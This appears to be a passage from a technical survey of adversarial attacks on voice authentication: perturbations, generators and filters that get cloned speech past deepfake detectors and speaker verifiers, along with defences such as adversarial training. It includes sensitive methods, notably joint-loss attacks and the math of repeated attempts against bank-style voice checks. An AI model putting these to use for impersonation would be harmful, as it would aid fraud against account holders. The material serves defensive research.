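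The two views are compatible. Missing high frequencies can be good evidence that speech came from an unfamiliar synthesiser if its user hasn't tried to hide the gap, but an attacker who can edit the waveform can easily forge that evidence. Training a detector to rely on it less gives up some useful information to make the detector harder to fool. Cui and colleagues' results suggest that, with a small perturbation budget, this need not reduce performance on clean audio.

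### Attacks made by a generator network

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each recording. An attacker can instead train a generator, a network that takes any fake and outputs a version that detectors are likely to accept. The heavy computation happens once, during training, and each new fake then needs only one pass through the generator.

Uddin, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, trained three such generators with different architectures. Each learned to stay close to the original audio while fooling both a companion network that separated real from altered speech and a group of existing detectors. A penalty encouraged closeness but set no hard limit on how much any sample could change, so these attacks have no budget in the sense used here. Averaged over seven detectors, accuracy on ASVspoof 2019 fell from 95.49% to between 49.10% and 70.36%, depending on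 the generator. On In-the-Wild, a collection of recordings from online media, it fell from 99.44% to between 34.65% and 44.95%.

Their defence puts a second generator in front of the detector and passes every incoming recording through it. The regenerated copy should differ noticeably from real speech, which has never been through a generator, and less from an attacked fake, which already contains traces of one. A network takes the original and the copy together and learns embeddings that place real pairs near one another and far from attacked pairs. A small classifier then decides whether the recording is real or attacked.

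The attacking generator is fixed before the defence is trained and is never updated in response, so this is not adversarial training in the strict sense. Uddin and colleagues report average accuracies of 98.1% to 99.6% on their three data sets when attack and defence used the same generator architecture, and 98.6% to 98.9% when they used different ones. They describe the second case as a test against unknown attacks, but they do not say whether the classifier had trained on output from the attacking generator. If it had, only the defender's generator was new.

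Among the earlier defences they also compared with SHIELD, Wu and colleagues' SENet defence reached 53% to 68% accuracy against the generator attacks, and Kawa and colleagues' LCNN defence reached 60% to 85%. Those low scores support Khan and colleagues' warning that training on one kind of attack gives limited protection against another. The comparison doesn't rank the methods fairly, because SHIELD had trained on this kind of attack and the others had not.

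Some of the reported numbers are hard to interpret. One of the seven undefended detectors scored 0.32% under attack on the 2019 data. The attack doesn't alter real speech, so a detector that normally works could score this low only if the test contained hardly any real speech. A model that called everything fake would score nearly 100% on such a test. Uddin and colleagues don't report separate error rates for real speech or for unattacked fakes, though a detector in use would encounter both far more often than a generator attack. They also trained on attacked fakes and unaltered real speech, which lets a detector learn the attack's marks as a shortcut. SHIELD relies on this shortcut by design, which makes it more serious that nobody tested it against a generator trained to fool it. Uddin and colleagues leave diffusion models, filtering, added noise and time-frequency manipulation to future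 work.

### Searching through ordinary distortions

In practice, audio passes through codecs, noise reduction and echoing rooms before it reaches a detector, and these can change the verdict even without an attacker. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes how Resemble AI, which sells voice synthesis and deepfake detection, looks for such failures in its own detector.

Proteus uses a library of 35 kinds of audio transformation in about 110 settings, including MP3 compression, reverberation, background music, simulated internet calls and pitch shifts. It tries each one alone, keeps those that move the detector's score furthest, adds a second transformation to each of these, and repeats. Audio reaches the detector only if a speech recogniser's transcript differs from the original in fewer than 15% of words and a speaker embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.80 with the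 original, so that the words and the voice stay recognisable.

Müller and colleagues ran the search on four real and four fake recordings. Of 17,405 chains of two or three transformations, 4,847 passed the check. The detector's score runs from 0 for bona fide to 1 for spoofed. Artificial reverberation followed by the Opus codec, which many internet calls use, changed one real recording's score by 0.99. The effect also depended on the order and combination of transformations. In one chain, simulated room acoustics and automatic volume control added 0.16 and 0.13 to the score, and MP3 compression then added 0.51.

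The 100 chains with the largest effect all made real speech look fake. Müller and colleagues infer that the detector's main weakness is false alarms, perhaps because the distortions resemble the glitches of older synthesisers. Eight recordings are too few to settle this, since four other fakes might have been closer to the decision boundary. If the pattern holds, the practical answer to the labelling question is to keep labelling real speech as real after this kind of change. Otherwise, a detector could learn to treat echo as evidence of spoofing and reject Ana when she makes an internet call from a tiled bathroom.

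Resemble AI then transforms real and fake training recordings with the chains that Proteus found, retrains the detector, and runs the search again. This resembles adversarial training because an attack on the current model supplies the next round of training data, but the two methods differ greatly.

| | Gradient-based training | Proteus |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Parameters and gradients | Scores only |
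| What the search covers | Any small change to each sample or cell | Chains from about 110 fixed settings |
| What limits the change | A numerical budget | Words and voice must survive |
| When the attack is recomputed | For every batch | After each round of retraining |
| What each training recording gets | Its own perturbation | A chain found on eight other recordings |

Proteus needs only scores, so it can search codecs, which gradients do not pass through cleanly. It can also make changes far larger than any budget used in this field. Halving the volume changes a sample of 0.5 by 0.25, which is 125 times the budget of 0.002 common in waveform attacks, yet nobody would call it tampering. However, Proteus covers almost none of the perturbations that PGD searches, and there is no particular reason to expect that retraining on reverberation and codecs will make a detector resist computed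 perturbations. Training on random noise did little to protect the speaker identification models described earlier.

Müller and colleagues give no error rates for the detector after retraining, so the benefit is still unmeasured. They also propose an agent that would search longer chains of transformations by learning which one tends to work after another, but they have not evaluated it yet.

*Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) applies adversarial training to the choice of detectors. In its system, ROGUE, a large language model such as GPT-5 receives a recording, decides step by step which of several detectors to run, and then gives a verdict. A second component picks a distortion from a list and raises the probability of picking those that cause wrong verdicts. Training improves the instructions that guide the language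 model and leaves the detectors unchanged. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two components. The distortions are everyday changes such as compression and pitch shifting, and none is computed from gradients.

Li and colleagues trained ROGUE on WaveFake, a set of synthetic speech, and tested it on equal numbers of real and fake recordings, so accuracy is a fair measure. Over 15 distortions it averaged 91%, compared with 89% for the best single detectors and 88% for the same kind of system without the adversarial component. Ten of the distortions barely reduced any detector's accuracy. On the other five (two codecs, pitch shifting, time stretching and coarse rounding of the samples), ROGUE averaged 74% and the best single detector 70%. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruptions* had already found that detectors handle noise well but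 do badly on neural codecs, which compress speech by running it through a neural network. On EnCodec, one such codec, ROGUE's accuracy was 67%, where guessing gives 50%.

On eight data sets without added distortion, ROGUE averaged 95%, compared with 92% for the version without the adversarial component. Two of the single detectors averaged 97%, so an operator with mostly clean audio would do better with one strong detector and no language model.

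## Can one recording fool both models at once, and can both be hardened against it?

Most of the attacks described so far had to fool only one model. A fraudster with a clone of Ana's voice has to get a single recording past both the verifier and the detector, and the two requirements can conflict. The detector responds to traces of synthesis, which can share frequencies with the features that identify a speaker, so a change that hides the traces may also make the voice less like Ana's. Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Malafide* that distortion strong enough to get a spoof past the detector may also cause the verifier to reject it.

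### One perturbation, two scores

The toy detector from earlier, paired with a toy verifier, illustrates the conflict. The detector multiplies four samples by 2, −1, 3 and −2 and accepts totals above zero. The verifier multiplies the same samples by 1, 3, −1 and 1 and accepts totals above 0.33. A clone with samples 0.10, 0.05, −0.02 and 0.08 scores 0.35 with the verifier, which accepts it, and −0.07 with the detector, which rejects it. The attacker may change each sample by up to 0.02.

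| What the attacker raises | Detector score (needs more than 0) | Verifier score (needs more than 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.07 | 0.35 |
| Detector score only | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Verifier score only | −0.15 | 0.47 |
| Both, equally weighted | 0.05 | 0.39 |

An attack on the detector alone fools it, but the verifier no longer matches the recording to Ana. An attack on both models gains less against the detector, mainly because it raises the second sample, which has three times as much weight in the verifier, and the system accepts the resulting recording.

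Attackers express this compromise as a joint loss. In the form that Kamel and colleagues give, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;L_{\text{ASV}}(x+\delta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{CM}}(x+\delta)$$

where $x$ is the cloned recording, $L_{\text{ASV}}$ falls as the voice scores closer to the target speaker, and $L_{\text{CM}}$ falls as the detector's score for bona fide speech rises. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much speaker similarity the attacker gives up for progress against the detector. In the toy example, a single-step attack with any $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 3 fools both models. With a smaller weight the detector still rejects the clone, and with a larger one the verifier does.

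No single value of $\lambda$ works in general, because the two losses are usually in different units. As with linear score fusion, a weighted sum can also let a large improvement on one model hide a failure on the other. A low joint loss therefore doesn't guarantee that both models will accept the recording, so an attacker has to check it against both thresholds.

### A network that hides the synthesis and keeps the speaker

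Gomez-Alanis, Gonzalez-Lopez and Peinado (2022), in *Adversarial Transformation of Spoofing Attacks for Voice Biometrics*, attacked both models with a trained generator, the kind of network that the *SHIELD* researchers later turned on detectors alone. Their adversarial biometrics transformation network (ABTN) has five convolutional layers, takes the log power spectrum of a spoofed recording and outputs an altered spectrum. During training, the detector and the x-vector network stay frozen, and gradients pass through both to update ABTN. With full access to the target, the loss is

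$$L=\lVert r(p)-\tilde p\rVert_2+\beta\,\lVert e-\tilde e\rVert_2$$

Here $p$ and $e$ are the detector's class probabilities and the x-vector for the original spoof, and $\tilde p$ and $\tilde e$ are the same quantities for the altered one. The function $r$ sets the detector's target by replacing the bona fide probability with ten times the largest probability in $p$, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. If the detector gave a spoof a 5% chance of being bona fide and a 95% chance of being fake, the target becomes about 91% bona fide.

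The weight $\beta$ multiplies the speaker term, so raising it helps preserve the voice, whereas raising $\lambda$ in the general form gives more weight to fooling the detector. Gomez-Alanis and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 after trying different values on validation data. The speaker term can still matter at such a small weight because it is a distance between x-vectors, which has no upper limit, while the detector term is a distance between two sets of probabilities and can't exceed about 1.4.

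The speaker term only keeps the x-vector where it was, so ABTN doesn't make a poor clone sound more like Ana to the verifier. The attack needs a spoof that already passes verification. ABTN also has no perturbation budget, so only the x-vector penalty limits the size of the change, and Gomez-Alanis and colleagues report no listening test.

In the black-box test by Gomez-Alanis and colleagues, the attacker sees only accept-or-reject decisions, trains substitute models to reproduce them, and then trains ABTN against the substitutes. The target detector was an LCNN and its substitute a larger SENet. The target and substitute verifiers were more alike. Both scored x-vectors, the target with PLDA and the substitute with a small neural network, and the paper describes training only one x-vector network. To train both substitutes, the attacker also needs separate decisions from the detector and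 the verifier, while a real service might reveal only the final decision.

The tests used ASVspoof 2019 and altered only the spoofs. The joint EER covers the whole cascade. A recording that either model rejects gets a score of minus infinity, and the EER is calculated for target speakers against a single pool of impostors and spoofs. The table gives EERs in per cent, and the budgets limit the change to each spectrogram cell.

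| Black-box attack | Logical access, detector | Logical access, joint | Physical access, detector | Physical access, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 20.13 | 4.77 | 13.37 |
| FGSM, ε = 1 | 8.15 | 25.44 | 35.64 | 26.54 |
| PGD, ε = 1 | 7.02 | 25.37 | 44.42 | 26.77 |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 2.01 | 14.13 | 1.02 | 11.82 |
| PGD, ε = 2 | 4.97 | 22.62 | 29.29 | 25.28 |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 0.00 | 2.45 | 0.00 | 11.79 |
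| PGD, ε = 5 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.00 | 11.79 |
| ABTN | 35.19 | 39.15 | 95.17 | 36.63 |

ABTN did far more damage than the gradient attacks, and it preserved the speaker's identity as intended. The verifier's own EER, with spoofs counted among the impostors, rose only from 31.10% to 31.52% in logical access and from 18.62% to 18.87% in physical access. In both cases the joint EER under ABTN was higher than the verifier's alone, so a bank facing this attack would have done better without the detector, which stopped few spoofs and still rejected some genuine customers.

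The combined system was weak before any attack, with a joint EER of 20.13%, which leaves the joint figures less room to rise. Kamel and colleagues list ABTN under white-box attacks with a gain of 27 to 51 points, but those are the black-box gains in the detector's EER over the best FGSM or PGD result. In the white-box test, ABTN's joint EER was about ten points higher than that of the best PGD setting.

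The 95.17% for replayed speech needs particular caution because ABTN altered the spectrum after the microphone had captured the sound, when the attacker has no control in the physical access scenario. A real attacker would have to play the altered recording through a loudspeaker, which would change it again and leave new traces of replay.

### Why a larger perturbation helped the defender

The gradient attacks in the table failed. With a budget of 5, FGSM and PGD made the system much better at rejecting spoofs than it was with no attack. In logical access, the joint EER fell from 20.13% to about 2.5%.

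Two effects contributed to the improvement. The attacker computed the perturbations on the substitute SENet, and at this size they didn't move the LCNN's score in the intended direction. They added conspicuous noise to the spoofs alone, so the detector could separate the classes almost perfectly. The noise also damaged the voice, so fewer spoofs matched the target speaker and the verifier's EER fell from 31.10% to about 19%. Many spoofs still matched, so much of the improvement came from the detector.

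Gomez-Alanis and colleagues write that the effect appears at budgets of 2 and above. Their table supports this for FGSM but not for PGD, which at a budget of 2 still raised the joint EER by about 2.5 points in logical access and 12 in physical access.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the system resists large perturbations. Every perturbation allowed by a budget of 1 is also allowed by a budget of 5, so for any loss $L$

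$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 1}L(x+\delta)\;\le\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 5}L(x+\delta)$$

and the worst case can't improve for the defender as the budget grows. When measured damage falls, the attack has failed to find the perturbations that a smaller budget already contained. An attacker who noticed the problem would simply use the smaller perturbation. A researcher who tested only a budget of 5 would have reported a combined system that seemed immune to gradient attacks, when the same system was clearly vulnerable at a budget of 1.

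### Transfer attacks on the waveform

Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner set a stricter test in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*. Their attacker wants to impersonate a specific customer in a banking app or a phone call. The attacker has about 15 minutes of the customer's speech, enough to clone the voice, and delivers the audio digitally. The attacker doesn't know the system's models or training data and so trains substitute models. The recording has to pass the verifier and the detector, contain the words the system asked for, and sound like the customer to an employee who might review the call.

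Kassis and Hengartner took 20,000 spoofed recordings from the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set. The target detectors were two LCNNs, one half-size and one full-size, and a SENet. Each substitute detector had a different architecture from its target and different training recordings, but the fakes in both training sets came from the same synthesis systems. The substitute and target verifiers were both i-vector systems that differed mainly in size, so the verifier side of this test was also easier for the attacker. The success rate is the share of spoofs that both target models accepted.

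Without perturbations, 71.65% of the spoofs passed the target verifier, but only 1.45% to 3.90% passed both the verifier and the detector. The next table shows the best black-box success rate (%) against each target for perturbations computed against the substitute detector only, the substitute verifier only, or both through a joint loss.

| Target detector | No perturbation | Detector only | Verifier only | Joint |
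|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN, full size | 1.45 | 22.73 | 11.59 | 34.09 |
| LCNN, half size | 3.90 | 52.24 | 36.10 | 73.50 |
| SENet | 3.64 | 66.58 | 93.57 | 91.49 |

The paper's headline figure of 93.57% came from the attack that did not take the detector into account. Kassis and Hengartner explain that pulling a clone's features towards a real recording of the victim also removes some traces of synthesis. Perturbations that strengthen the match with the speaker can therefore help to hide synthesis, even though perturbations that hide synthesis can erase the speaker's identity.

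Each figure is the best across several waveform budgets and substitutes, and an attacker without access to the target can't know which combination will work. With a SENet as the substitute, raising the budget from 0.001 to 0.007 increased the joint attack's success against the half-size LCNN from 46.3% to 73.5%, but cut its success against the full-size LCNN from 34.1% to 4.6%. Averages over all six pairings of substitute and target give a fairer comparison of the three losses.

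| Waveform budget | Detector only | Verifier only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 26.4 | 21.7 | 37.1 |
| 0.003 | 30.5 | 40.9 | 44.3 |
| 0.005 | 31.0 | 44.3 | 45.0 |
| 0.007 | 30.4 | 40.5 | 44.5 |

The joint loss helped most at the smallest budget, where on average it beat either single loss by more than ten percentage points. At a budget of 0.005, its average lead over the attack on the verifier alone was less than one point. The joint attack's success at that budget ranged from 5% to 87% depending on the pairing, so the choice of target detector mattered much more than the choice of loss.

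In the white-box setting, where the attacker can compute gradients through both models, the second model gave almost no protection. Unperturbed spoofs passed the attacker's own combined systems 1% to 9% of the time, while the joint attack with a perturbation budget of 0.001 passed at least 99.99% of the time. A second model does hinder an attacker who has to guess how it works.

Kassis and Hengartner also tested the older approach of perturbing a spectrogram and rebuilding the audio. They attacked a detector without a verifier, which should have been easier. Across six pairings and perturbation budgets from 0.1 to 20, the highest black-box success rate was 10.5%, and the detector in that case already accepted 8.1% of unperturbed spoofs. ABTN instead trains a network to make the changes, but it also edits a spectrum, and Gomez-Alanis and colleagues don't describe rebuilding audio from the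 result. Their black-box figures may therefore overstate how well the attack would work as a recording.

The extra requirement to preserve the words hardly hindered the attack. Kassis and Hengartner compared a speech recogniser's transcripts of 25 successful joint examples with those of the same spoofs before perturbation. Eighteen pairs matched. Of the other seven, five came from spoofs that were already unintelligible, and in one the perturbed version gave the more accurate transcript. Leaving out the five unintelligible spoofs, they counted 19 successes out of 20. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the idea that a perturbation limited to a few thousandths of full scale rarely changes the words that people hear or machines transcribe.

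### Repeated attempts

Kassis and Hengartner followed the preprint with *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, presented at a security conference in 2023. The University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* reports a 99% success rate after six attempts against some of the less sophisticated systems. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals can break voice authentication with 99% success rate* reports lower rates against Amazon Connect, a commercial product, with 10% for one four-second attack and over 40% in less than thirty seconds.

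These figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones because they count several tries. If $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If attempts are independent, a 99% success rate after six attempts corresponds to about 54% for each attempt. For the commercial system, seven four-second attempts at 10% each would give 52%, which is consistent with the reported "over 40%". Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a clone that failed once may fail again for the same reason. Still, the calculation shows why limiting attempts is a useful defence even when the models stay the same. With a limit of two, the attacker's chance against the commercial system would be about 19%.

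### One perturbation for many recordings

Computing a new perturbation for each recording takes time, which is awkward during a live call. A universal perturbation avoids this because the attacker computes one pattern in advance and adds it to any recording. The joint version averages the loss over many spoofs:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_{\text{ASV}}(x+\delta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{CM}}(x+\delta)\big]$$

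A universal perturbation is harder to find because one $\delta$ has to work for different sentences and synthesisers, so it can't exploit the peculiarities of a single clip. Panariello and colleagues name a 2022 study of such perturbations, led by Xingyu Zhang, as the closest prior work to their own. Its perturbations attacked the verifier and detector together and didn't depend on how the attacker had made the fake. They did depend on the speaker, so an attacker would have to compute a new one to impersonate someone else. Panariello and colleagues also criticise the study for setting no explicit limit to protect the quality of the speech. Their own filter-based attack doesn't depend on the speaker, because it relies on the clone to fool the verifier and uses the filter to fool the detector.

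Few papers have reported joint attacks since then. Kamel and colleagues describe their own 2025 attack, the Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA), a black-box method that alters parts of a cloned voice's spectrum that they consider inaudible. It got past combined systems 82% of the time, but they warn that compression or a phone line might remove the changes. Their survey also lists SiFMimicEvader, a 2025 attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time against RawNet2 and AASIST but targets only the detector. Their literature search ran to March 2026, but they list no attacks on detectors or combined systems from that year.

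Kamel and colleagues describe cloning a voice and then perturbing the clone as the most realistic threat to deployed systems, and they note that researchers haven't established whether the effects of the two steps reinforce each other or merely add up. To find out, researchers would need to compare perturbed clones with human impostors whose speech carries a perturbation of the same size. Kassis and Hengartner used only spoofs, so their results can't answer the question.

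### Training the detector against its own attacker

Gomez-Alanis, Gonzalez-Lopez and Peinado (2022), in *GANBA*, turned the idea behind ABTN into a defence. The name stands for generative adversarial network for biometric anti-spoofing. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces fakes and a discriminator learns to recognise them, and each improves by competing with the other. Here the generator alters spoofed speech and the spoofing detector is the discriminator. In outline, the generator $G$ solves

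$$\min_G\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{spoofed}}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(G(x)),\text{bona fide}\big)+\beta\,\lVert e(G(x))-e(x)\rVert\Big]$$

while the detector's parameters $\theta$ solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{bona fide}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\text{bona fide})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{spoofed}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\text{spoofed})+L(f_\theta(G(x)),\text{spoofed})\big]$$

The first objective is the joint attack with the x-vector held fixed. The second trains the detector on bona fide speech, ordinary spoofs and altered spoofs. *Voice Biometric Systems based on Deep Neural Networks*, an overview of Gomez-Alanis's doctoral thesis, describes each training step as both attacking and defending the system.

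In this form of adversarial training, the generator replaces the PGD search and the speaker penalty replaces the budget. Each example takes less computation, but the generator may miss a perturbation that would work on a particular recording. GANBA alters only spoofs, so the detector can also learn to recognize the generator's traces, the shortcut that made SHIELD's results hard to interpret.

*GANBA* compared four ways of hardening the LCNN detector. The table gives the EERs for logical access, in per cent. With no attack and no defence, the detector's EER was 5.85% and the joint EER 19.87%.

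| Defence | Detector, PGD attack | Detector, GANBA attack | Joint, PGD attack | Joint, GANBA attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on FGSM | 8.42 | 20.34 | 24.68 | 40.12 |
| Training on PGD | 8.07 | 17.65 | 23.12 | 38.39 |
| Training on GANBA's attacks | 5.33 | 5.45 | 19.22 | 19.66 |
| Detector trained inside GANBA | 4.46 | 4.75 | 18.15 | 18.53 |

Training on gradient attacks helped against those attacks but left the detector vulnerable to GANBA's generator. The detector trained within GANBA had the lowest EER under every attack. The pattern was the same in physical access, where this detector's joint EER under the GANBA attack was 11.36%, compared with 34.32% after PGD training. Training with the generator therefore also protected against FGSM and PGD, which is less surprising because they were the weaker attacks in this setting.

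Gomez-Alanis and colleagues also conclude, without establishing it, that the GANBA detector is better at detecting ordinary, unaltered spoofs, because it improves on the undefended system's joint EER by 2.13 points in logical access and 1.96 in physical access. Both differences come from comparing the undefended system without an attack with the hardened system under FGSM. Their table has no result for the hardened detector on unaltered spoofs. The comparison assumes that FGSM makes a spoof harder to detect, but their earlier experiments with a budget of 5 showed that it can make one easier to detect.

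The GANBA attack may also be a weak test of the GANBA detector. The two networks trained against each other, so the generator had partly adapted to the detector. But if the detector becomes too good too early, the generator receives little useful gradient and stops improving, and its failure is then little evidence that the detector would resist a stronger attacker. A convincing test would freeze the finished detector, train a new generator against it from scratch with several starting points and several values of $\beta$, and then run a waveform attack on both models. Neither the results nor the discussion in the thesis overview mentions such a test.

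The defence also did not harden the verifier. With spoofs included among the impostors, the verifier's EER stays between 29% and 31% in every logical access row, with or without a defence. GANBA's attack was designed to leave the x-vector unchanged, so the verifier itself was not under attack. An attack like Kassis and Hengartner's, which moves the clone towards the victim, would test the verifier.

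### Combined systems trained on ordinary spoofs

Recent work on combined systems has trained the two models together for a different reason. A verifier and a detector built separately may each perform well and still combine badly. Kurnaz and colleagues train towards a common goal by using the a-DCF, the cost measure introduced earlier, as the loss. Counting errors gives no usable gradient, because a tiny change in a score usually changes no decision. The standard remedy replaces each yes-or-no decision with a smooth curve:

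$$R(t)\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+e^{-k\,(t-s_i)}}$$

Here $s_1,\dots,s_N$ are the scores of the target speakers and $k$ sets how sharply the curve rises. A target speaker whose score is far below the threshold $t$ counts as almost one rejection, and one whose score is near the threshold counts as about half. The same method works for the two kinds of false acceptance.

Kurnaz and colleagues keep the large networks that produce the speaker and detector embeddings frozen. They train the smaller layers that turn the embeddings into scores, calibrate the scores and fuse them, with an additional loss for each model to preserve its performance on its own task. On ASVspoof 5, their best system reached an a-DCF of 0.196, where 0 is perfect, and an SPF-EER of 7.6%. The training examples are recordings of target speakers, human impostors and spoofs. The training procedure doesn't search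 for a perturbation that would raise the fused score, so it isn't adversarial training in the sense used here.

Freezing the embedding networks also limits how much such training could help against crafted audio. If a perturbed clone produces the same two embeddings as a real call from Ana, every scoring layer that takes those embeddings as input must give both recordings the same score. Better fusion can help only when at least one embedding still contains evidence of the attack. Hardening against a joint attack would therefore require training the embedding networks too.

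Asali and colleagues' ELEAT-SAGA (2026) likewise trains a combined system on bona fide and spoofed speech without crafted perturbations. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) does the same, training one model to separate targets, human impostors and spoofs. On the ASVspoof 5 test set, that model did worse on several of the adversarial attacks, whose scores overlapped with those of real speakers. It also did poorly on MaryTTS, an ordinary speech synthesiser, so adversarial perturbations weren't the only cause. The paper leaves robustness to these attacks for future work.

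Even those attacks are weaker than an adaptive one, because the recordings were made before the model and are fixed. No published evaluation of these jointly trained systems appears to include an attacker who knows both models and the fusion rule and uses all of them to compute perturbations.

Such an attacker wouldn't need to choose $\lambda$ by hand. Under the non-linear fusion rule given earlier, the share of the gradient that goes to the detector's score is

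$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial \ell_{\text{CM}}}=\frac{\rho\,e^{-\ell_{\text{CM}}}}{(1-\rho)\,e^{-\ell_{\text{ASV}}}+\rho\,e^{-\ell_{\text{CM}}}}$$

and the rest goes to the verifier's. For the cloned voice that scored +6 with the verifier and −4 with the detector, with $\rho$ at one half, the detector's share is more than 99.99%. A gradient attack on the fused score would therefore work almost entirely on the detector until its score had nearly caught up, and would then divide its effort between the two. The rule that makes the system better at rejecting ordinary clones also gives a white-box attacker a joint loss that adjusts its own weight. This is no reason to avoid the rule, since an attacker could tune $\lambda$ anyway, but it makes the adaptive test easy to run.

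### What hardening both models would involve

The same observation suggests how to train a combined system on crafted audio. Its inner attack would maximise the fused score $s$ for callers whom the system should reject:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{target}}\big[L(s_\theta(x),\text{accept})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{impostor, spoof}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(s_\theta(x+\delta),\text{reject}\big)\Big]$$

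Here $\theta$ includes the parameters of both embedding networks. This objective avoids the labelling problem that arose for a detector trained alone, because the correct label for Ben's perturbed call is "reject". A developer who also worries about tampering that locks Ana out could perturb her recordings too and keep the label "accept".

Training both models together would take considerable compute, because each PGD step has to pass through two networks, one of which may be a large self-supervised model, and every perturbation depends on the enrolled speaker as well as the recording. The developer would also need loss terms that preserve each model's ordinary performance, because a fused score near the lower of the two scores gives little training signal to the model with the higher one.

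Hardening both models against everything may be unnecessary. Because a cascade needs both models to accept, for any set of attacked recordings

$$\text{accepted by the system}\;\le\;\min\big(\text{accepted by the verifier},\ \text{accepted by the detector}\big)$$

where each term on the right is the share accepted under the worst attack on that model alone. Suppose that a detector accepts at most 5% of clones under any perturbation in the budget. A joint attack with the same budget can't get more than 5% of those clones into the system, even if the verifier accepts all of them. A robust detector would therefore be enough against perturbed clones.

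It would do nothing about Ben, whose speech is human, so only the verifier can reject him. The verifier needs to resist perturbations of human impostors' speech, while the detector needs to resist perturbations of spoofs. This division is more manageable than asking each model to handle both. It also lets researchers use separate white-box tests of the two models to set an upper bound on the success rate of a joint attack, provided that the tests come close to the worst case and report false acceptances at the thresholds the system will use.

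A genuine customer, by contrast, is rejected if either model rejects the call. If a hardened verifier wrongly rejects 3% of Ana's calls and a hardened detector wrongly rejects 5%, the cascade rejects between 5% and 8%, depending on how often both models reject the same call.

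## What happened when ASVspoof 5 put adversarial attacks in its test?

Researchers usually choose which detectors to test their attacks on, or which attacks to test their defences against. In ASVspoof 5, the 2024 edition of the challenge, the organisers chose the attacks and 53 teams submitted systems. The test set included two adversarial attacks that were not in the training data, Malafide and Malacopula. Both are filters that an attacker applies to speech that is already fake.

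### Malafide, a filter for each synthesiser

A filter replaces each audio sample with a weighted sum of that sample and its neighbours. In Malafide, which Panariello and colleagues introduced in 2023, the sample itself always has a weight of 1, so the filtered recording is the original plus a correction:

$$x'[n]=x[n]+\sum_{i\neq 0}m_i\,x[n-i]$$

The attacker collects spoofs from one synthesiser and adjusts the weights $m_i$ by gradient ascent to raise the detector's average score for them. The attacker makes a separate filter for each synthesiser because each leaves its own traces.

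Suppose a synthesiser leaves a faint 4,000 Hz tone in its output. At 16,000 samples a second, the tone repeats every four samples, as in 0.1, 0, −0.1, 0. A filter that adds each sample to the one two places earlier removes this tone completely, because 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, but makes a 1,000 Hz tone 1.85 times as strong. One filter that Panariello and colleagues computed against RawNet2 cut the signal sharply at about 450, 900, 1,300, 4,000 and 8,000 Hz, which suggests that the detector relies on traces of the synthesiser near those frequencies.

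A Malafide filter applies the same weights throughout a recording, so it works on new sentences of any length. It may have only 257 weights, whereas an additive perturbation needs a value for every sample. The attacker computes the weights in advance and can then filter speech during a live call, with a delay of about 8 milliseconds. Malafide has no perturbation budget, so only the fixed central weight and the filter's length limit the distortion. In informal listening tests, the longer filters added audible reverberation.

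Panariello and colleagues used the ASVspoof 2019 logical access data. They computed filters on half of the spoofs from each synthesiser in the evaluation set and tested them on the other half. They tried seven filter lengths, from 65 to 4,097 weights. The table gives each detector's highest EER across those lengths, in per cent. The self-supervised detector uses a wav2vec 2.0 front end.

| Filter computed against | AASIST | RawNet2 | Self-supervised detector |
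|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.71 | 3.29 | 1.01 |
| AASIST | 13.87 | 23.93 | 3.63 |
| RawNet2 | 2.35 | 21.95 | 1.83 |
| Self-supervised detector | 0.23 | 12.00 | 12.30 |

In the white-box tests, the filters raised the EERs to between 12% and 22%. They transferred unevenly to other detectors, and those computed against the self-supervised detector made spoofs easier for AASIST to detect at every length.

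RawNet2 did worse against a filter computed on AASIST than against any filter computed on RawNet2, so 21.95% is not its worst case. The white-box attacks also got weaker at the longest filter lengths, although a long filter can copy any shorter one by setting its extra weights to zero. The search therefore missed stronger filters, and the large-budget gradient attacks on combined systems in the previous section had the same problem.

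### The combined system that held up

Panariello and colleagues also tested Malafide on three combined systems, each with a different detector. White-box filters of 257 weights raised the SASV-EER from 1.23% to 11.21% with AASIST and from 2.62% to 6.96% with RawNet2. With the self-supervised detector, the rate rose only from 1.46% to 1.57%.

Panariello and colleagues think that fooling the more complex detector takes more distortion, and that this distortion stops the clone from matching the target speaker. This is the conflict between verifier and detector described earlier, and here it helps the defender. The explanation is plausible, but they don't report the verifier's error separately, so the results can't confirm it.

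The choice of filter length also favoured this system. They used 257 weights because that length did the most damage on average across the systems, but it did the least damage to the self-supervised detector, with an EER of 6.81% compared with 12.30% at 1,025 weights. A longer filter might have done more damage to the combined system, or it might have distorted the voice too much to pass the verifier. They suggest computing future filters against both models, which would answer the question.

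### Malacopula, a filter for each speaker

Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *Malacopula*, turned the approach on the verifier. Malacopula feeds the recording through $K$ parallel branches. Branch $k$ raises every sample to the power $k$ and applies its own filter, and the attack adds up the results:

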